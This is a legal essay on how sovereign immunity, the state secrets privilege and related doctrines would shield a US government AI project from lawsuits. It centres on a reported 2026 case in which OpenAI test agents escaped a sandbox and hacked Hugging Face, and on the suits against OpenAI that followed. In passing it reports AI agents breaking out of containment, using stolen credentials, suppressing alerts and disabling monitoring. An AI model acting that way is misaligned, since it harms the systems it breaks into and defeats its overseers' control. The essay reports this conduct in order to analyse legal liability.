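# Sovereign immunity, state secrets and other legal shields for government AI projects

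## What changes in law when a government runs an AI project

A government AI project is an advanced AI programme that a government owns, runs or directs, whether with its own staff or through contractors. In the United States, several legal doctrines limit what a court can do about such a project. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government unless it has consented, normally by statute. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Under the political question doctrine, judges decline to decide an issue that the Constitution gives to Congress or the President, or that no legal standard governs. Courts developed all three long before anyone built an AI system. A private company has no sovereign immunity, and only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, so a federal agency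 can avoid a trial that a company could face for the same damage from the same system.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and another of its models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them, according to City & State Pennsylvania's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The AI agents (models that carry out many steps without a person directing each one) escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,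 reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, demanded explanations from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, gives that state's position. Lawsuits followed, including one that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

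LASST's suit against OpenAI over its agents' Hugging Face breach relies on California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly entering someone else's system without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that, under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove that the entry was made knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

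California then filed its own suit in the same court on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them. The California Attorney General's office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring they needed. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta counts it among "80 known incidents". OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI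 lab has identified.

If a federal laboratory had run the same test, the agency could move the case from San Francisco Superior Court to federal court under 28 U.S.C. § 1442, which gives federal agencies and officers that right when they are sued in state court. Bonta would then have to find an act of Congress that consents to this kind of claim. Even then, California's nuisance and consumer laws might not bind the laboratory. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities obtain state air-pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly authorized it. A federal laboratory would also normally have no profits to give up.

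The loss of evidence might hurt more. Bonta draws on two of OpenAI's own publications. In October the company disclosed that agents inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published a research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta still complains, the Associated Press reports, that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations. A classified laboratory would probably publish neither document, and Hugging Face would know that somebody had broken in but might never learn who.

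OpenAI may well win California's suit, which was less than three weeks old in early December 2026. But OpenAI has no immunity to plead, whereas a federal agency that does might never have to address whether its tests were safe.

### Five things a plaintiff needs

Anyone who sues the federal government over an AI project needs five things, roughly in this order:

1. A government that has consented to the suit. Consent takes the form of a waiver, a statute by which the government agrees to a defined kind of claim. Sovereign immunity ends any case that no waiver covers.
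2. Standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Classification, the executive's formal marking of information as secret, can make standing impossible to prove, because people who cannot find out whether a secret system touched them cannot show that it hurt them.
3. A justiciable question, one fit for a court to decide. The political question doctrine takes some questions away from judges altogether, most often in war and foreign affairs.
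4. Usable evidence. The state secrets privilege removes it, and sometimes the whole case goes too.
5. An effective remedy, either money or an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop). Deference, the extra weight that judges give to a government judgment, does much of its work here: a judge may find a likely violation and still refuse to halt a programme that officials describe as vital to security.

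The plaintiff needs all five requirements, so the government can win by defeating any one of them. In a suit against OpenAI, the first does not apply. The others remain in some form, since private defendants routinely contest injury and remedies, but the company cannot keep its own files from a judge by declaring them secret.

There are decent reasons for these rules. Paying a judgment takes public money, and the Constitution leaves spending to Congress. A trial over a weapons programme can reveal details of the weapon to an adversary. Judges have little experience of weighing military threats, and a public laboratory answers to elected officials in a way that OpenAI does not. The argument about elected officials is the weakest for AI projects, because the secrecy that keeps a programme out of court also prevents voters and most members of Congress from knowing what it does.

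### Forms of government control

How much protection a project gets depends on who employs the people and who owns the machines.

A laboratory staffed by government employees, like the Naval Research Laboratory, has the fullest protection. It is part of the federal government, so every claim against it requires a waiver of sovereign immunity. Federal law also protects its employees from most personal liability for ordinary negligence at work.

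The government owns the Sandia National Laboratories site, and a contractor runs it for the Department of Energy. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main waiver of sovereign immunity for injuries, excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency. Someone injured by Sandia's staff would therefore usually sue the contractor, which has no sovereign immunity of its own but can sometimes use a version of the government's defences.

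Anyone can sue a private company working under a classified contract as they would any other company. But if the case depends on the contract, the government can intervene and claim the state secrets privilege over the evidence, even though nobody has sued the government.

Government shareholding gives a company very little legal protection. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Bank of the United States v. Planters' Bank of Georgia* (1824) that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's dealings. The modern test for whether a corporation is part of the government, at least for constitutional claims, comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about the passenger railway Amtrak. It requires that the government created the corporation by special law to further governmental objectives, and that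 it keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors. A minority stake in an existing AI company falls well short of this test.

A government can control a developer through licences or threats without owning it. Officials tell the developer which models it may release, or let it know what will happen to its contracts if it refuses. The developer remains liable for what its models do. To challenge the pressure in court, it would usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main statute under which courts review and set aside agency action. An APA suit normally requires a final decision by the agency. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had one in 2026, a supply chain risk designation, which is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. A developer that gives in after a phone call has no such decision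 to challenge.

### Where the United States stood in late 2026

The federal government was relying on shareholdings and informal pressure. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, counted 40 companies in which the government held equity. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that no agency publishes an official list and that outside counts disagree. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, listed thirty ownership deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025.

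The portfolio began with the chipmaker Intel. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) recounts that the government bought 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, in August 2025 and became its largest single shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price was grant money that Intel was already due to receive. The deal also removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant, according to Fortune (2026). This matters legally because the government can enforce a grant condition in court and anyone can read it, whereas a large shareholder exerts influence mostly through conversations.

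The administration says it needs its ownership stakes for national security and to compete in fields such as AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The updated list of Trump ownership stakes in private companies*. Klaassen sees them as bids for control with no exit strategy. The think tank CSIS is less critical. Its *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* says the holdings could reduce dependence on China but could politicize corporate decisions without enough constraints.

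President Donald Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026); Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that all the leading AI companies do the same. None of the three reports describes a completed deal.

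Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security, in June. By mid-October the administration had an unpublished framework for model releases, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had complained about an "ad-hoc" strategy. Anyone who wanted to challenge these arrangements in court would first have to obtain their details.

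On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The task force is still far short of a state laboratory, but some people were openly calling for nationalization, the transfer of a private developer, or of its models and computers, to government ownership or control. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute for directing industry, to take the AI companies without paying their owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman concedes that none of the books behind the argument had proposed nationalization, which suggests the demand was new even on the American left.

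### The imagined project and its claimants

By early December 2026, the US government had not taken over any frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models). Suppose it takes a developer's models and computers and runs them as a classified federal programme. Some of the engineers become federal employees and others stay on as contractors. The programme's AI agents probe foreign networks, sort intercepted messages and help choose military targets. Its budget, test results and accidents are secret.

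Seven claimants then go to court. The last column gives the requirement that looks hardest for each at the outset.

| Claimant | Complaint | What the claimant wants | Hardest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that the project's agents hacked | Agents escaped a test and broke into its servers | Compensation | Consent to suit |
| A state government | The project's tests endanger residents and infrastructure | An order to change the tests | Consent to suit |
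| A citizen who suspects surveillance | The models may be reading private messages | An order to stop | Standing |
| Relatives of people killed in an AI-assisted strike abroad | A model helped to pick the wrong target | Compensation, or a ruling that the strike was unlawful | A justiciable question |
| The developer whose models were taken | The government seized its main assets | The models back, or their full value | An effective remedy |
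| An excluded vendor | An agency barred its products as a security risk | Reversal of the ban | Usable evidence |
| An employee who objects | The employee reported a danger and lost a security clearance | The clearance and the job | A justiciable question |

The developer probably starts in the best position. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and Congress has long let owners sue for it, although a court would have to value property that may have no market. The citizen starts in the worst position, because he or she has only a suspicion and the information that could confirm it is classified. A hacked company at least has server logs, and the relatives know who died.

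## Sovereign immunity: when the United States has agreed to be sued

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, so a company hacked by a federal AI laboratory may have no case even if it has complete server logs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2008) explains that only Congress can give that consent. An agency head cannot consent to a suit, even after admitting fault.

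Judges also read the consent narrowly. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot complained that federal agencies had unlawfully shared records revealing his HIV status. The Privacy Act allowed claims for "actual damages". The Supreme Court found the phrase ambiguous, resolved the doubt in the government's favour and ruled out payment for mental distress. The same limit would apply to people whose private data a government model mishandled.

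### Defenders and critics of the rule

The rule came from England, where nobody could sue the king in his own courts without permission. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave it a more modern basis in *Kawananakoa v. Polyblank* (1907), reasoning that there can be "no legal right as against the authority that makes the law". That reasoning poorly fits a country whose Constitution also binds lawmakers. Defenders of the rule now rely more on Congress's control of public money and on the separation of powers, since a large enough damages award lets a judge punish a policy that elected officials chose.

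Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, replied in *Against Sovereign Immunity* (2001) that the Constitution does not mention the federal government's immunity, and that a rule leaving people with no remedy for unlawful injuries is hard to reconcile with due process. An economic objection is that an organization has less reason to prevent accidents if it doesn't have to pay for them.

The economic objection is weaker than it looks because the Treasury pays most judgments against the United States from a standing appropriation, the Judgment Fund, and the agency at fault often loses nothing from its own budget. Daryl Levinson's *Making Government Pay* (2000) argues that officials respond far more to political costs than to financial ones. If so, lawsuits would discipline a government AI project mainly by making information public, and they would reveal very little about a classified project.

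Congress has consented to a great deal despite the rule. Most of that consent is in three statutes:

| Statute | What a plaintiff can get | Which court | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Tort Claims Act (1946) | Money for injury, death or property damage | Federal district court, without a jury | Policy choices, combat, foreign injuries, many intentional wrongs |
| Administrative Procedure Act (waiver added in 1976) | Orders and declarations | Usually a federal district court | Money damages, the President, wartime field commands |
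| Tucker Act (1887) | Money due under a contract, a statute or the Constitution | Court of Federal Claims | Torts and most injunctions |

### Suing for negligence

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or trespass, for which courts award compensation. Before 1946, almost anyone wronged in this way by the federal government had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill, according to *Federal Tort Claims Act*, a reference chapter on the statute. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) replaced most of those bills with lawsuits. It makes the United States liable for harm that a federal employee negligently or wrongfully causes at work, if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the employee acted.

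The hacked company must first send the agency a written claim for a specific sum, within two years. If the agency denies the claim or does nothing for six months, the company can sue. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

State law normally determines whether anyone did wrong. Negligence has its ordinary meaning, which the Navy's claims regulation, in the eCFR, gives as failing to use the care that "a reasonable person would exercise". The company could also plead trespass to its computers. In California, that claim would require harm to the machines, because the state's supreme court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic access is not enough if it neither damages nor impairs a system. The company might therefore have a weak trespass claim if agents copied files but left everything running, even if the investigation was expensive.

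The FTCA does not allow claims based on strict liability, which is liability without fault. Many states impose it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), property owners in North Carolina sued over damage from the sonic boom of a military flight. They could not prove that anyone had planned or flown it negligently, and the Supreme Court held that the FTCA does not cover strict liability for dangerous activities. A court could one day decide that testing autonomous hacking agents is abnormally dangerous when a company does it, but that decision would not make the United States strictly liable under the FTCA for the same tests at a federal laboratory.

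### Policy choices and broken rules

The widest exception in the FTCA protects "discretionary functions" and applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The Supreme Court set the test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). A judge first asks whether the employee had a choice. If a federal statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribed what to do, the exception does not apply. Otherwise, the judge asks whether the choice was the kind Congress wanted to protect, meaning one open to social, economic or political considerations.

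*Berkovitz* is a useful precedent for AI because it concerned the release of a dangerous product. A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without the test data that regulations required and had approved the release of a batch that failed safety standards. The Court allowed the claims to proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

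*Gaubert* helps the government. A shareholder blamed federal regulators for the losses of a Texas savings bank they had become closely involved in running. The Court held that day-to-day operational decisions can also count as policy, and that the officials need not have weighed any policy at the time, so long as the decision was open to policy analysis.

Whether releasing the agents was a policy choice depends on which decision the company attacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges several separate failures. One is that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards when it tests experimental models. A federal laboratory that did this would call it a judgment about how much risk to accept for better information on enemy capabilities, and it would very likely win. In *Allen v. United States*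 (1987), people living downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests sued over cancers and won some awards at trial. The Tenth Circuit threw the awards out. It held that the exception covered the government's decisions about safety measures and public warnings, as well as the decision to test. (Congress set up a compensation scheme for the downwinders three years later.)

California also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment. A failure of that kind is much harder to describe as a policy decision. In *Whisnant v. United States* (2005), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over mould in a naval base's grocery store. The court reasoned that the exception protects the design of a safety programme but usually not its execution, and that technical judgments about safety are rarely political. A company in California could sue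 in its home state and rely on that decision.

California's third allegation, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, would be the most useful. Against a federal laboratory, it could defeat the exception at the first step if the policy were binding and specific. A rule such as "No test model may have a route to the public internet" would qualify, unlike "Staff should take appropriate precautions." In April 2025 the White House budget office issued mandatory practices for agencies' high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, but its memorandum, M-25-21, exempts national security systems. For a classified project, the only binding rules might be those the project wrote for itself, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

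### *Martin v. United States*

In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled out one way around this exception. The case arose from a 2017 FBI raid on the wrong house near Atlanta. The team leader had relied on a personal GPS device, and nobody noticed the street sign or the number on the mailbox. The officers broke down the door, set off a stun grenade and held an innocent family at gunpoint.

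The family sued for negligence and for intentional torts such as assault. The FTCA excludes 11 intentional torts, but after two similar raids in Illinois, Congress restored six of them for cases involving federal law enforcement officers. The Eleventh Circuit had held that this change overrode every exception in the statute, including the one for discretionary functions. But it had still ruled that the government was not liable, under a constitutional defence for acts that furthered federal policy and complied with federal law.

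The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both positions. It held that intentional tort claims against officers must still get past the discretionary function exception, and that the government does not have the constitutional defence. The second holding would help the hacked company, because an agency could not defeat its claim merely by showing that the tests served federal policy and broke no federal law.

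The justices did not decide whether the exception protects plain carelessness, and lower courts disagree. The Fourth Circuit has held that it does not cover "individual carelessness or laziness", while the Eleventh Circuit had suggested that it covers any choice that federal law does not specifically dictate. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in a separate opinion that the Eleventh Circuit's approach would protect a federal official's bad driving unless a rule prescribed each turn of the wheel. In *Gaubert*, the Court had given careless driving as an obvious example of what the exception does not protect.

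The Martins have since lost again against the government. ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit held that its precedents still shielded the United States, although the family could pursue claims against the agent who led the raid. The judges urged their full court to reconsider those precedents. Misreading a satellite map involves very little policy judgment, yet the government was still immune, so a company suing in Atlanta over a badly configured test network should expect difficulty.

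The *Harvard Law Review*'s note on the case, *Federal Tort Claims Act*, criticizes the ruling as very narrow and predicts that the confusion will continue. Harvey (2026), in *Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception*, proposes that in law enforcement cases the government should have to prove that the exception applies, and that the exception should not cover operational staff who have no authority to make policy. If courts extended these changes to laboratories, people could sue the government over a technician's mistake, but usually not over the director's decision to run the test.

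### War, foreign servers and deliberate wrongs

Further exceptions would protect a military AI project. The FTCA excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the computerized Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a warplane, killing all 290 people aboard. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the families' suit in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the exception covered the armed hostilities in the Persian Gulf even though Congress had not declared war. Relatives of people killed in an AI-assisted strike would probably lose for the same reason.

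Claims "arising in a foreign country" fail as well. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this bar depends on where the injury happened, even if officials planned the act in the United States. If agents at a laboratory in Maryland wreck servers in Frankfurt, the owner of the servers probably cannot recover. An American company that rents space on those servers could argue that it suffered the loss at home, but cloud storage makes the location of an injury hard to settle. The Army's claims regulation, also in the eCFR, does not apply the foreign-country bar to some separate administrative schemes for overseas claims, in which military officials decide whether to pay.

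*Feres v. United States* (1950) bars service members from bringing FTCA claims for injuries "incident to service". A soldier run over by an autonomous vehicle on a training range would get military benefits but could not sue the government under the FTCA. The statute contains no such exception for peacetime injuries; the Court inferred it. Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly called for the Court to reconsider *Feres*.

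The intentional tort exception is less of a problem for the hacked company. The exception lists assault, deceit, misrepresentation and interference with contract rights, but not trespass. In *Hatahley v. United States* (1956), federal range managers in Utah had rounded up and sold Navajo families' horses without giving the notice the rules required. The Supreme Court held that this was a wrongful trespass the FTCA covers, and that the managers had no discretion to do it. If officials deliberately sent agents into an American company's servers against a clear rule, *Hatahley* would be the company's best precedent.

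### Can an AI agent be an employee?

People took the horses in *Hatahley*, but in an AI break-in software chooses the target, finds the flaw and uses the stolen password, perhaps without any person knowing. The FTCA covers only acts and omissions of an "employee of the Government", which 28 U.S.C. § 2671 defines to include officers, staff, members of the armed forces and "persons acting on behalf of a federal agency in an official capacity".

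A court would almost certainly hold that an AI agent does not fit that last phrase and so is not an employee, even though it acts on an agency's behalf. Federal law's general definition of "person" covers individuals and organizations such as companies and partnerships, and does not mention machines. In *Adams v. United States* (2005), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat even a corporation as a government employee under the FTCA. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law, because an inventor must be a human being. Courts also tend to read waivers of sovereign immunity narrowly.

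The plaintiff therefore has to identify a negligent person. Courts have long treated government machines this way. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug's barge ran aground because an automatic lighthouse had gone dark. The owners of the cargo and vessels alleged that Coast Guard staff had failed to check the battery and the relay that switched the light on, and the Supreme Court let the case proceed. *A Technological Dream Turned Legal Nightmare*, a law journal note, considers the same kind of question for the Global Positioning System, which also runs without a person directing each signal.

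An AI agent is a harder case than a lamp. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that such systems weaken the direct link between what people intend and what a system does, a link on which tort law depends. Suppose the laboratory's staff built a sensible sandbox, monitored it and followed every rule, but the agents found a flaw that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen. No employee would have been negligent, and strict liability is unavailable under *Laird*, so the company would bear the whole loss.

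California's new law, which bars AI developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, would only partly close this gap. Courts apply state liability rules under the FTCA, so a court could apply this law once it had found that a federal employee committed a wrongful act. But a state legislature cannot remove the requirement that an employee committed the act, because only Congress can widen the waiver of immunity.

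The company has a better chance if staff told the agents to break in, or knew that they would, because a court can then treat the software as a tool and the break-in as the staff's own act. Earlier incidents also help the company show that a break-in was foreseeable. After the Hugging Face break-in, the next laboratory will find it difficult to argue that nobody could have expected one.

The requirement of a human employee can also work against the government. The discretionary function exception protects the judgment of "a federal agency or an employee". If the AI agent is neither, its decision to attack a particular server is not protected discretion, and the government has to defend a human decision. The government will usually defend the decision to run the test, while the company will base its claim on the failure to monitor it.

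LSU Law's guide to the FTCA explains that claims against the government over defective products generally fail, either because a contractor was responsible or because the choice of product was discretionary. The company would probably face the same obstacles if it sued over a model that the government merely bought.

### Orders without damages

A company that mainly wants to stop the testing can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Since 1976, the act has waived immunity for suits seeking "relief other than money damages" against federal agencies and officers. A judge can set aside an agency's decision if it was unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency ignored an important issue or gave no reasonable explanation.

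But the company must challenge a final agency action, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) has to complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. An escape does neither, so the company would have to challenge something like the order that approved the test programme, assuming that it could learn of one and show its legal effect. It also cannot ask a judge to make the laboratory safer in general, because the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that courts can compel only a specific action that the law already requires. If a regulation required an outside audit of every sandbox and the laboratory had skipped it, a judge could order the audit.

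The most practical request may be the modest one of asking the agency to delete any company files it holds. If the agents copied the company's files and the agency formally refused to delete the copies, the company could challenge the refusal, since a deletion order is not money damages.

The APA leaves out several things that matter for a military or presidential AI project:

- **The President.** The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency". Plaintiffs usually sue the officials who carry out the order, but if the President personally makes the final decision there may be no agency action to review.
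- **Wartime command.** The APA excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war or in occupied territory". In *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), about giving unapproved drugs to troops in the Gulf War, the D.C. Circuit read this as covering commands in combat zones and around battles, and it still reviewed the drug rule written in Washington. An order to use a targeting model on the battlefield would fall inside the exclusion. A test protocol at a domestic laboratory probably would not.
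- **Matters "committed to agency discretion by law".** Some statutes give a judge nothing to measure a decision against. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA's director could dismiss any employee whenever he considered it advisable for the country's interests, and the Court refused to review such a dismissal under the APA. It did allow the employee's constitutional claims. A statute telling an official to run AI tests "as the Secretary deems advisable" would have much the same effect.

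Congress could therefore put much of an AI project beyond the APA with a few words in the law that creates it.

### Contracts, takings and cancelled grants

The Tucker Act allows plaintiffs to recover money from the United States without proving negligence. It covers claims based on a contract, on a statute or regulation that requires payment, or on the Constitution, chiefly the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of just compensation. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Federal State Governmental Liability and Tort Claims Chart* (2018) notes that the Act excludes tort claims, which belong under the FTCA. A developer whose models the government seized would start with a Tucker Act claim.

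The hacked company has no contract with the laboratory, so it would have to argue that the agents took its property. The Federal Circuit distinguished a taking from a tort in *Ridge Line v. United States* (2003), where water draining from a postal building ran onto a shopping centre's land. For a taking, the government must have intended to invade the property, or the invasion must have been the direct, natural or probable result of something it authorized. The government must also have gained a benefit at the owner's expense, or interfered with the owner's rights substantially and often enough to amount to a taking.

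One escape over two or three days looks like an accident, which is a tort rather than a taking. The company would have a better takings case if agents had occupied its servers for months and used its computing power for the laboratory's work. It would also want to show that the laboratory authorized the activity, whereas its FTCA claim is stronger if the staff broke the rules. The company cannot safely pursue both claims at once, because under 28 U.S.C. § 1500 the Court of Federal Claims has no jurisdiction while a suit based on substantially the same facts is pending against the United States in another court.

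In 2025 the Supreme Court made the boundary between the APA and the Tucker Act more important. The administration had cancelled large numbers of grants, and recipients had won orders under the APA restoring them. In April, the Court issued an emergency order about teacher-training grants in *Department of Education v. California*. A 5–4 majority found that the government was likely to show that the claims were for money due under contracts, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In August, the Court ruled in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* that recipients of research grants could challenge the policy guidance in district court, but probably had to seek their cancelled grants in the Court of Federal Claims.

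A university that lost federal funding for AI safety research after criticizing a government model could face the same split. The Court of Federal Claims can award money, but that might take years, and the research team would probably have left by then. The court also has no general power to order the agency to restore a programme. Both rulings were interim orders, although the justices have told lower courts to follow such orders in similar cases.

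### Suing an official who had no power to act

When none of the three statutes fits, a plaintiff can try an ultra vires claim, arguing that an official acted wholly outside their legal authority. Under *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), an official who exceeds the limits Congress set is no longer acting for the sovereign, so immunity does not apply. If the claim succeeds, the court can order the official to stop but cannot award compensation.

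The Supreme Court made ultra vires claims harder to win in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a landowner objected to a federal licence to store nuclear waste in west Texas. They had not become parties to the licensing proceeding, so they could not use the normal route to court. They argued instead that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to grant the licence. The Court ruled against them 6–3. It held that such a claim can succeed only if the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute, and the law gives the plaintiff no other adequate way to get review. The majority said these claims rarely succeed.

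The hacked company could not succeed by arguing that Congress never authorized dangerous AI tests without identifying a prohibition. It would have a stronger argument if the CIA had run the project, because the National Security Act denies the CIA police powers and "internal security functions". A programme that scanned American companies for domestic threats might violate that restriction. Even then, the company would have to explain why an APA suit was not good enough.

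### California's suit against a federal laboratory

Most of California's case against OpenAI would fail against a federal defendant. The state wants civil penalties, and no waiver covers them. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to let a state collect fines for past pollution at a federal uranium plant, even though Congress had consented to some penalties in the same environmental laws. California has no comparable AI statute to rely on. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits, the Associated Press reported. That demand would fail against a federal laboratory even if the laboratory had profits, because neither the FTCA nor the APA allows that kind of monetary relief.

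The claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety would also be barred if the defendant were the United States. The FTCA excludes claims for misrepresentation and deceit, and the Supreme Court has applied the exclusion to careless misstatements as well as lies. A federal laboratory could publish far too optimistic assurances about its sandbox and owe nothing to people who relied on them.

If agents damaged California's own computers, the state could probably file an FTCA claim like any other owner. It would face the same arguments about policy choices and negligent humans as the hacked company, and could recover at most the cost of the damage.

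An order to fix the testing has the best chance of surviving, though in altered form. Under *Hancock v. Train*, California probably could not enforce its own nuisance law, but it could try a nuisance claim under federal common law, the small body of law made by federal judges. Michigan and four other states did this when they feared that invasive Asian carp would reach the Great Lakes through Chicago-area waterways that the Army Corps of Engineers helped to run. In *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), the Seventh Circuit held that the APA's waiver covered the claim and that the states had shown a real risk. It still denied a preliminary injunction, partly because federal agencies were already working on the problem, and in 2014 it upheld the dismissal of the suit. A laboratory that had formed a task force on sandbox escapes could likewise argue that it was already working on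 the problem.

California would also lose much of its power to investigate. It served subpoenas on OpenAI before suing. The complaint accuses the company of stonewalling, but also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A federal agency can instruct its employees not to answer subpoenas, under a practice that the Supreme Court upheld in *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), and federal appeals courts have held that state courts cannot force them to comply. California could ask a federal judge to review the refusal under the APA, but it would have to do so without knowing whether the agency had lost control of any agents.

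## Suing the contractors and officials instead

A plaintiff who cannot sue the United States can still sue the companies and people who did the work. In the imagined project, these could be the company that runs the laboratory, the developer that trained the model, or individual officials and engineers. Contractors do not share the government's immunity, and in early 2026 the Supreme Court cut back other protections that lower courts had given them. Officials are much better protected, because Congress and the Court have left very few ways to collect damages from federal employees for what they do at work.

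### Contractors that follow orders

*Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940) protects a contractor that does what the government lawfully told it to do. The company built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract, and the river then washed away 95 acres of a farm. The Supreme Court held that the landowners could not recover from the company. A contractor acting for the government is liable only if it exceeded its authority or the government could not validly give that authority.

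Contractors came to call this "derivative sovereign immunity" and argued that it spared them a trial. The Court rejected that reading in February 2026, in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO ran an immigration detention centre in Colorado where detainees had to clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and could do other jobs for $1 a day. A former detainee sued. The trial judge found that nothing in the federal contract directed GEO to adopt these rules, and GEO tried to appeal immediately. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion held that *Yearsley* is an ordinary defence, since it covers only lawful conduct, so GEO could not appeal until the trial court had finished. A trial judge can still allow an early appeal, as *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* points out, but a contractor that faces a public trial has more reason to settle.

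If a contractor ran the laboratory whose agents hacked the company, the contractor would argue that the escape, like the erosion in *Yearsley*, resulted from work the government ordered. The comparison is weak because erosion was the expected result of building the dikes as instructed, whereas agents that leave a sandbox have probably gone beyond what the contract allowed. If the agency did order the break-in, the company would argue that no statute let the agency authorize entry into an innocent American firm's servers.

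### Products built to specification

A developer that only supplies a model would rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach but drowned because he could not get out. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded $725,000. By 5–4, the Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

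1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment met them; and
3. the supplier warned the United States of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

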